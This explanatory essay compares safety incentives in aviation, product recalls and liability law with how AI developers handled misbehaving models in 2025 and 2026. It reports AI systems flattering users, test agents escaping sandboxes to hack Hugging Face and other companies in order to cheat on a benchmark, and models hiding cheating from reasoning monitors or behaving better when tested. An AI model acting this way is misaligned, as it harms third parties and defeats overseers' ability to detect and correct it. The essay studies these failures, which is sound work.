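Commercial aviation has the most impressive long-run record. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures the risk that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. He calculated the latest figures with his former student Jan Reig Torra, and Fortune (2025) and MIT News report them alongside figures for earlier decades.

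| Period | Passenger boardings worldwide for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

At the latest rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 37,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash. The risk has roughly halved every decade. MIT News' *Study* calculates that passengers were about 39 times safer in the latest period, which includes both 737 MAX crashes, than in the first.

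Individual years vary a lot around this trend. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths on board among 40.6 million flights in 2024, up from one fatal accident and 72 deaths in 2023. In June 2025 an Air India crash killed 241 people on board.

Airlines and aircraft makers had good commercial reasons to prevent crashes, but regulators also approved aircraft, licensed pilots and inspected airlines. Government investigators published the causes of accidents, so every airline could learn from each crash. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually without a penalty from the FAA. Because all of this happened over the same decades, we cannot tell from the worldwide trend how much of the improvement came from incentives.

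The history of one alarm shows how closely these causes are connected. In the late 1960s Donald Bateman, an engineer at a private company, developed a device that warned pilots when they were about to fly into the ground, and a few airlines bought it voluntarily. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then required the alarm on large American airliners, which made the other airlines adopt it too.

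Two changes in American law in 1978 help to separate the causes a little. The first let airlines set their own fares and choose their routes, while the safety rules stayed in force. *Fear of Flying*, a survey of research on airline safety (Rose, 1991), reports that the accident rate fell by 54% between the ten years before the change and the ten years after, although critics had feared that price competition would make airlines cut corners. One study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down. Airlines seem to have saved money on maintenance without making it worse, which is what we would expect if their incentives work.

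In the other change, the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft to small towns and had much worse safety records than the big carriers. It required better-qualified pilots, more training and stricter maintenance. Deaths per passenger fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because there were fewer accidents from equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather. But the commuter airlines that flew on behalf of Allegheny, a large jet airline, already had an overall safety record as good as the jet airlines' in the 1970s. Allegheny's need to protect its reputation may have made these partners safer, as the FAA's rules later did for other commuter airlines.

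### What recalls cost shareholders

Economists have tried to measure how much a company loses when a defect comes to light. They usually use an event study, in which they measure how much the company's share price moved on the news after subtracting the movement of the overall market.

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied 32 drug recalls from 1974 to 1982 and 116 large car recalls from 1967 to 1981. Over the two weeks around a drug recall, the maker's shares fell an average of 6.1%, a loss about twelve times the direct cost of the recall. For cars the fall was 1.6%, or about $200 for each car recalled, while General Motors' figures for 1982 imply it spent only about $35 per car on recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman thought buyers must be losing confidence in the company's other products, and concluded that such losses were a powerful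 deterrent.

Their results also showed the shares of rival companies falling by about 1%, which is puzzling because a recall should send customers to those rivals. Car recalls were also so common that investors must have partly expected them. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, corrected problems in the car recall data and found little evidence of significant losses to the makers or their rivals. Later researchers with larger samples did find losses, but generally smaller ones.

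Even the original figures might not have worried a manager, because after about four in ten of the car recalls the maker's shares did not fall at all. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, examined how shareholders' losses would look to managers who thought about risk in different ways, and doubted that the stock market alone would discipline carmakers. As with Vioxx, the loss comes only when the defect becomes known, so a large penalty for recalls may encourage a company to make safer products or to keep quiet about dangerous ones.

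Jarrell and Peltzman tried to compare shareholders' losses with the full cost of a defect in one case, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that had been linked to the deaths of some users. Its maker, A. H. Robins, lost about $150m in share value when the danger became public in 1974. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that legal fees and uninsured claims would cost the company only $38m in 1974 money, on top of about $5m for withdrawing the device, so the fall in share value appeared larger than the cost of the defect. But claims kept growing, and Robins filed for bankruptcy in August 1985. It eventually had to provide a fund of about $2.5bn for injured women. Discounted at 10% a year, the rate Jarrell and Peltzman had used for the earlier claims, that was worth roughly $600m in 1974. Investors had therefore underestimated the cost by a factor of about four, and Jarrell and Peltzman, with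 another decade of evidence, by a factor of about sixteen.

### What crashes cost airlines

A crash gives a cleaner test than a recall because nobody can hide it. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) covers 74 fatal airline accidents between 1962 and 1985. After the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.5% over two days, or about $12m in 1990 dollars. Passengers barely reacted to crashes before 1978. After later crashes, the airline seemed to lose the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, but this estimate rests on 13 accidents and could easily be due to chance.

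Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) asked whether investors distinguish between airlines that were to blame for an accident and airlines that were unlucky. They divided 56 accidents into 34 caused by pilot error and 22 in which the airline was not at fault. Shares fell by 2.3% over two days after the pilot-error accidents, a loss of about $31m, and higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of that loss. The fall was about half as large after the other accidents, and Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punished only airlines at fault. Rose points out that the estimate for the other accidents is so imprecise that the two groups may not differ.

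These sums are small next to the harm. If a crash kills 50 people, the deaths alone represent a loss of $150m at $3m a life, the lower end of economists' estimates around 1990. A fall of $12m or $31m in the airline's value is 8% or 21% of that. Insurers compensate the victims, and airlines pay for this through their premiums whether or not they crash. But the extra liability premiums after a crash added up to less than one year's normal premium, so an airline that became more dangerous would have paid for only a fraction of the additional harm.

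Aircraft makers' losses depended heavily on what the regulator did. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979 and killed 273 people, its maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its share value in four days. It lost about another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10, but recovered some of this loss when bad maintenance emerged as the likely cause. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the FAA did not ground the fleet and the shares moved with the market. Boeing's losses from the 737 MAX, which far exceeded the value of the lives lost, also came mainly from a grounding.

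Passengers avoided the DC-10 only briefly after the Sioux City crash. In the first two weeks, about one in three who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it, but bookings were almost back to normal within eight weeks. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably the most important quality of a flight. He attributes this to market failures. One difficulty is that passengers cannot see how well an airline maintains its aircraft.

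Rose warns against reading too much into a small market reaction. Passengers might ignore a crash because they do not follow safety records, or because they already expect a small number of accidents and would desert any airline whose record was clearly worse. In the second case, the threat of losing passengers would keep airlines safe enough that passengers never left. Event studies cannot distinguish these possibilities, so we also need evidence on what firms do when their incentives change.

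### Tylenol

The largest dollar loss in Jarrell and Peltzman's drug sample followed the recall of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. In late September 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. The company recalled its Tylenol capsules nationwide within about a week, and its recall is among the most admired in American business. It expected to spend $50m on the recall and another $50m on safer packaging and winning back customers, while its shares lost more than $1bn in value. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from more than a third to less than a tenth, but it recovered most of this within a year.

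Johnson & Johnson's incentives worked when someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The company had a great deal to lose, acted quickly and kept its customers. But the cause was easy to find, because cyanide kills quickly, several healthy people had died in one area within days, and the remaining capsules still contained the poison. Officials linked the deaths to Tylenol within two days. The poisoned bottles came from different factories, so investigators concluded that the killer had tampered with them in or near the shops. The company could therefore withdraw Tylenol without admitting a mistake and sell it again in a sealed package. Merck could not have saved Vioxx with new packaging, because the drug itself was dangerous.

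Johnson & Johnson kept selling capsules, which are easier to tamper with than solid tablets, until another woman died of cyanide poisoning in 1986. In 2009 the same subsidiary responded very differently when a batch of Motrin, another painkiller, might not dissolve properly. It had contractors pose as shoppers and buy up the packets, with instructions not to mention a recall. The Motrin fault was much less dangerous than the cyanide, but the company had also caused it, and the public did not know about it.

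### When incentives changed

Rose (1990) studied what airlines did when they were short of money, following 35 American carriers from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was five percentage points higher, for example 10% instead of 5%, its accident rate the following year was about 5% lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15% lower. The connection was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist for the largest. Big airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year, and the FAA may watch them more closely.

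All these airlines wanted to avoid crashes, but those with less money seem to have spent less on preventing them. Bad management might instead explain both the losses and the accidents. Still, the result fits the theory that a firm worried about surviving this year gives less weight to an unlikely accident.

Companies became less likely to recall products where laws made it harder for shareholders to sue managers, according to research described by the American Marketing Association (2024). The researchers argue that managers want to avoid the immediate cost of a recall, and that the threat of a lawsuit makes them consider the larger loss that may come later. The drop in recalls probably doesn't reflect fewer defects, since it is hard to see why protecting managers from lawsuits would make products safer.

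Some firms respond to liability by keeping few assets that could be used to pay damages. A small firm can do hazardous work for a large one, pay out its profits and close before anyone falls ill. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to hazards that cause disease many years later. Between 1967 and 1980, as courts became more willing to award damages, the number of small firms grew in the more hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations economy-wide by about 20%. Other changes in these industries may explain part of the growth, so the figure is uncertain.

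Judson Boomhower (2019) found a better test in the Texas oil industry. An old, unplugged well can leak oil and salt water into the ground, and a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with it. In the early 2000s Texas made producers post a bond, usually by paying an insurer to guarantee that they would clean up. This gave insurers a reason to charge risky producers more or turn them away.

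About 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately, and most of them were small firms with poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest four-fifths cut their oil production by about 5%, while the largest fifth carried on as before. Pollution of groundwater fell sharply. The rule had little effect on firms that could already pay for their own damage, which suggests that liability had already led these firms to take care, but not the others. Trout cites both studies as evidence that firms with few assets take too little care, and cites Boomhower's as evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

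### Whether product liability is necessary

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2010), argues that lawsuits may add little for widely sold products, such as cars and common drugs, if customers and regulators already make companies careful. News of a danger in such a product spreads quickly and hurts sales, regulators have good reason to pay attention to it, and many victims have insurance that covers their medical bills. Lawsuits also cost a great deal. The paper reviews research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and finds no convincing evidence that more lawsuits reduced accidents.

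In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), the law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that a few inconclusive studies cannot show that lawsuits fail to deter. They added that regulators miss dangers and that buyers often know too little to protect themselves. They also argued that the law gives an injured person the right to hold the responsible company to account, and that a calculation of accidents and legal fees leaves out the value of this right.

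Polinsky and Shavell are persuasive about the cost of lawsuits, but the evidence that lawsuits do not improve safety is thin. General Motors' ignition switch counts against their argument, because the car was widely sold, the regulator declined to open an investigation, and a family's lawsuit exposed the fault. Their argument also gives little support to the view that companies need no outside pressure, since they consider liability unnecessary partly because regulation exists. The case for relying on the market is even weaker when products harm third parties. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that market forces add to or replace liability much more effectively when the victims are customers.

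### Frequent and rare harms

Incentives have worked best where accidents are frequent enough for companies and customers to learn from them. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert) studied 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011. After a carmaker recalled more cars, it had fewer injuries and recalls in later years, partly because its cars became more reliable. Federal law requires carmakers to act on safety defects, so the results do not show what they would have done on their own.

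American car insurers are a purer example. They pay for crashes every day, so they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only a car's front corner hits a barrier. No federal standard required cars to pass it, and only three of the first eleven models did well. Carmakers soon began redesigning cars to earn better ratings. The insurers had enough claims to know which crashes were killing people, and buyers could compare cars before anyone was hurt.

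Catastrophes provide far less information. Suppose stronger incentives would halve a firm's yearly chance of causing one, from 1% to 0.5%. A researcher would need about 9,300 firm-years of data to detect the difference reliably, according to the formula used to size drug trials. An industry of ten firms would take 930 years to produce that much data. Airline crashes are much more common than that, but an early study of only 11 airlines still found no significant link between profits and accidents. Rose found one using three decades of records from 35 airlines.

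Aviation partly escaped this problem by studying near-accidents. For every crash there are many flights where an engine fails, a pilot misreads an instrument or two aircraft pass too close together. Airlines can learn from these incidents before anyone dies, as long as crews report them and someone shares the reports. Confidential reporting and published investigations made that possible. An airline acting alone would have had little reason to publish its mistakes where competitors could read them.

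The evidence therefore supports trusting producers' incentives most when harm is frequent, appears quickly, clearly comes from the product and falls on customers of a firm that can pay, and much less when harm is rare or delayed, or falls on strangers. Nobody knows what share of potential catastrophes companies prevent, because there is no count of the ones that did not happen. There is also almost no modern evidence on how large companies behave without a safety regulator, since nearly every firm in these studies had one.

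## What AI developers did about misbehaving models in 2025 and 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models come close to that missing case. In 2025 and 2026 no American agency had to approve a model before its developer trained, tested or sold it, but developers did have to worry about customers, rivals, lawsuits, bad publicity and possible new laws. Their conduct gives some idea of what these pressures achieve without a regulator that can refuse approval.

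### A model that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them asked it for deeply personal advice.

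OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, so the model's sycophantic behavior was a mild and very visible case of misalignment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it."

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update. OpenAI uses several scores to decide which of a model's answers to reward in training. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

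OpenAI had also tested the finished model. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later admitted was wrong.

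By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, let some volunteers try new versions early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

OpenAI corrected this defect in less than a week, whereas Merck took four and a half years to withdraw Vioxx. OpenAI's incentives worked under the conditions in which a producer's incentives should work best: the fault was easy to see, it affected the company's own customers, and the company had a working version to restore.

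But customers had also helped cause the defect. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the model, whereas the argument that misalignment is bad for business assumes that people dislike using a misaligned model. A company that trains its models on what customers enjoy at the time may produce behaviour that harms those customers later.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

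The agents were trying to cheat on the test by looking for solutions on other companies' computers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the intrusion, 93% were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had found it. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that it was unauthorised and refused to take part. At least one had doubts but went ahead when another agent told it to.

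Hugging Face's investigators traced about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face found that the agents opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed connected with the tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The damage seems to have been modest, but it fell on third parties. OpenAI's own customers lost no data and could use its products as usual.

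Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems, which they kept attacking until a security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out about its part in the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. General Motors, by comparison, took about twenty months to tell regulators what it knew about its ignition switch.

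OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

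OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to bad behaviour. It ran this software on many of its large training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the test.

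OpenAI's safeguards were therefore strong in the products its customers used and weak in tests that could mainly hurt other people. A firm that expected to pay only for harm to its customers would make the same choice. Part of the difference has a more innocent explanation, because a developer cannot measure a model's full capabilities while restricting it. But that does not explain the lack of monitoring, since monitoring an agent need not make it less capable. OpenAI also had a strong incentive to protect its own research systems, and the agents got into those too, so it most likely underestimated what they could do.

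OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, to investigate. They published a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. General Motors and Merck had also chosen who would investigate their failures and paid for the work. In OpenAI's favour, its own report described the warnings in May, which it had not asked the outside investigators to cover.

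### What other developers found when they looked

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped all its hacking tests and started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

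Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

Anthropic argued that these were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because the models had good reason to think their targets were fictional. This is fair for part of what happened, but in the most serious incident the model, Opus 4.7, realised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on each time. A newer model stopped once it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic hopes this means its models are improving, although it warns against concluding much from three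 incidents.

Other developers had similar problems. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its Muse models had broken into another company during a test that also involved Irregular. On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed this after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

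| Developer | First break-in | What led to the disclosure | Time until the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | The victim's announcement and OpenAI's own security alert | Under two weeks |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | A search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months |
| Google | May 2026 | A newspaper's inquiry | About four months |

Anthropic deserves credit for looking, since its victims might otherwise never have found out. Its search also shows how one company's openness can help another find the same fault, as published accident reports do for airlines. But Anthropic had the records from April onwards and examined them only after a rival's embarrassing disclosure.

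OpenAI's later disclosures came more slowly. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, accused it of keeping quiet about another incident. On 16 September, OpenAI revealed six more and announced a new process for employees to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. California's attorney general says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public by mid-November. Losing control of an agent does not always mean that it successfully attacked anyone.

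### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". In August it announced that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that relies on rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and on 26 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports another reason for the company's caution, which was early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might be dangerously good at hacking.

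The new controls soon failed. On 20 September a research model got limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but training continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems, and it closed the several they found. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, this time without internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but the 11-day pause fits 20 September.

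At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. This is some of the best evidence that incentives can work in advance, because OpenAI held back a new product before it had harmed any customer. The fault was also one that customers care about, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

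Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next major model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to help develop the next ones. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

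Amodei denied that a particular incident had prompted the delay and said he wanted to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety." He made the announcement 11 days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when he had good reason to reassure investors about growth. However, Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and nobody outside the company can check what the delay will cost it. For comparison, regulators grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months.

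Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved in the other direction. It had once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A respectable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may take the lead and the world may be no safer. But under the new policy, the commitment is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Managers chose to make the pauses later that year, and they could have decided otherwise.

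### What the companies stood to lose

The incidents do not seem to have driven many customers away. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70bn. An August report had put it at just over $40bn. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4tn, compared with $852bn in March. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65bn at the end of July. These revenue figures are unaudited annual projections from recent sales.

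Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81bn, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors valued the company at $2tn on the first day of trading and at about $1.3tn by the end of the month. Shares in AI companies were falling generally, so the drop is weak evidence of how investors judged Anthropic's safety. Neither company's shares were publicly traded in July, so economists cannot measure the market's reaction to the break-ins as they have for recalls and air crashes.

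This growth could mean that customers do not punish developers for harming strangers. Or customers may have reasonably judged that failures in tests of unreleased models had little to do with the products they were using. Sales might also have grown faster without the incidents. But if developers are careful because they fear losing customers, these figures would have given them little reason to worry.

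Lawsuits may be a bigger threat. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance, competed unfairly and misled the public about the safety of its products. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accused it of obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from raising concerns. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

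California is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI organisations for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would total $400,000, or about three minutes of revenue at $70bn a year. The court might instead count each consumer OpenAI misled, and the penalty for 200,000 violations would be $1bn. California also wants an order that could restrict how OpenAI develops and tests its models. As with Boeing, being made to stop could cost the company much more than the penalty.

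### Developers' views of the race

Amodei does not think competition alone will make developers careful enough. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace their progress. In November Amodei asked for a law under which government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. He also wanted to block the training or release of models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had also improved. He still opposed a complete halt, partly because he feared authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

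Company heads rarely ask for rules that would slow their own companies down. Amodei's proposal makes sense if each developer would accept a delay only when its competitors had to accept one too, and Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests the same thing. Amodei may also have other motives, since regulation can be harder on smaller rivals and a reputation for caution may attract customers.

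According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. This is close to the argument that a developer's own interests are enough to prevent catastrophic defects. Meta's delay supports him, although by then the company had disclosed that a Muse model had broken into someone else's systems.

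Governments have so far relied mostly on voluntary promises. In September, major developers signed an agreement at the White House that included outside checks on their safety controls but is not legally binding. OpenAI cited that agreement in November when it gave four outside groups access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold sensitive material. These evaluators may find problems OpenAI has missed, but unlike the FAA with Boeing, they cannot order the company to stop.

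### Who knew and who decided

In both of OpenAI's best-documented failures, some employees had noticed that something was wrong. The people who approved GPT-4o's launch knew that testers had doubts, but gave more weight to users' approval. In May 2026 one team saw agents communicating and using the internet, but the leaders who handled the crash in July did not understand what this meant. There is no good evidence that anyone senior foresaw an attack on another company and accepted the risk for profit. The second case is more like General Motors' ignition switch, where warnings did not reach the right people.

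After July, OpenAI's leaders could not claim to be unaware of the danger, and neither could Boeing's managers after the first 737 MAX crash. OpenAI's leaders responded better. They stopped much of the company's training within weeks, and stopped again when a model escaped in September, while Boeing kept the MAX flying until the second crash. But OpenAI could pause training and still sell its existing models, whereas grounding the MAX would have immediately stopped airlines from using Boeing's most important product.

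A company can act on bad news only if its employees are willing to report it. On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both sides. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues that new designs could make models harder to understand and control. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but even justified dismissals could make other employees more reluctant to talk to outside experts.

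OpenAI itself withdrew the flattering model after seeing how people were using it. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI stopped the tests because of its own security alert. Anthropic found its three break-ins because a competitor had announced one. No regulator ended any of these incidents, which is an important difference from thalidomide in the United States and the 737 MAX.

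Much of this record can be read as support for trusting developers' incentives. OpenAI fixed a visible defect in days and held back a new model that misbehaved, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays that no law required. The harm to outsiders was small compared with that in any of the older cases, and the companies learned from it quickly. But almost all of these steps followed an embarrassing incident. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next model after months of bad publicity and growing calls for regulation.

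The developers responded well to small accidents but had not taken easy precautions beforehand. OpenAI already had the software to monitor its tests, and Anthropic could have read its own records in April. Correcting faults after an accident may be enough if dangerous faults always cause minor, visible accidents first. It would not be enough if the first serious accident were a catastrophe, or if a model had hidden its aims from the people checking it.

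## Whether misaligned AI is the kind of defect a developer's incentives catch

Fear of losses can lead a company to fix only the faults that someone can find. A capable AI system might behave better when someone is testing it, unlike a faulty ignition switch, which works no better with an inspector in the car. A developer could then spend heavily on safety, see the faults disappear in tests and still sell a dangerous product.

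### Faults that tests may miss

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how this could happen in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes. In his story, early AI systems that answer customers' questions give false information or insult people. Companies put the systems in situations where they might misbehave, then train them by penalising bad answers and rewarding better ones. The faults become rare, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety because nobody buys an unsafe product. Later systems fake research data, or steal money when told to find a profitable trading strategy. Companies respond the same way, and recorded incidents fall again.

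Karnofsky gives two possible explanations for this fall in incidents. Training may have removed the bad behaviour, or it may have taught the systems to misbehave only where people are unlikely to notice, much as the cyclist Lance Armstrong looked unusually clean because he hid his doping well. A chart of incidents would look the same either way. A further trial could have shown which of two explanations for Merck's VIGOR results was right, but it is less clear what test would settle the question for an AI system that can recognise when it is being tested.

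Karnofsky offers this scenario to illustrate the danger, not to prove it, and says the details are very unlikely to match what happens. Experiments have since produced parts of it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used an OpenAI model's written reasoning to catch it cheating on programming tasks. The reasoning often stated the plan to cheat. When they penalised such reasoning heavily in training, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to secretly break rules or withhold information, which cut the rate of such behaviour in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it was probably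 being tested, and the model behaved worse when the researchers made it less likely to conclude this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

The best reply is that developers can examine more than a model's behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden aim, to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find the aim without being told what it was. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is representing from its internal calculations.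 The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies. This is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models. However, the teams knew the model might be hiding something, and the researchers had planted the aim. A more capable model with an aim that nobody planted could be much harder to audit.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the audit. Let *h* be the chance, before any testing, that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and let *m* be the chance that the tests miss it. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean result has such an aim is

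*hm / (hm + 1 − h)*

Suppose *h* is 10%.

| Chance that the tests miss a hidden aim | Chance that a model with a clean result has one |
|---|---|
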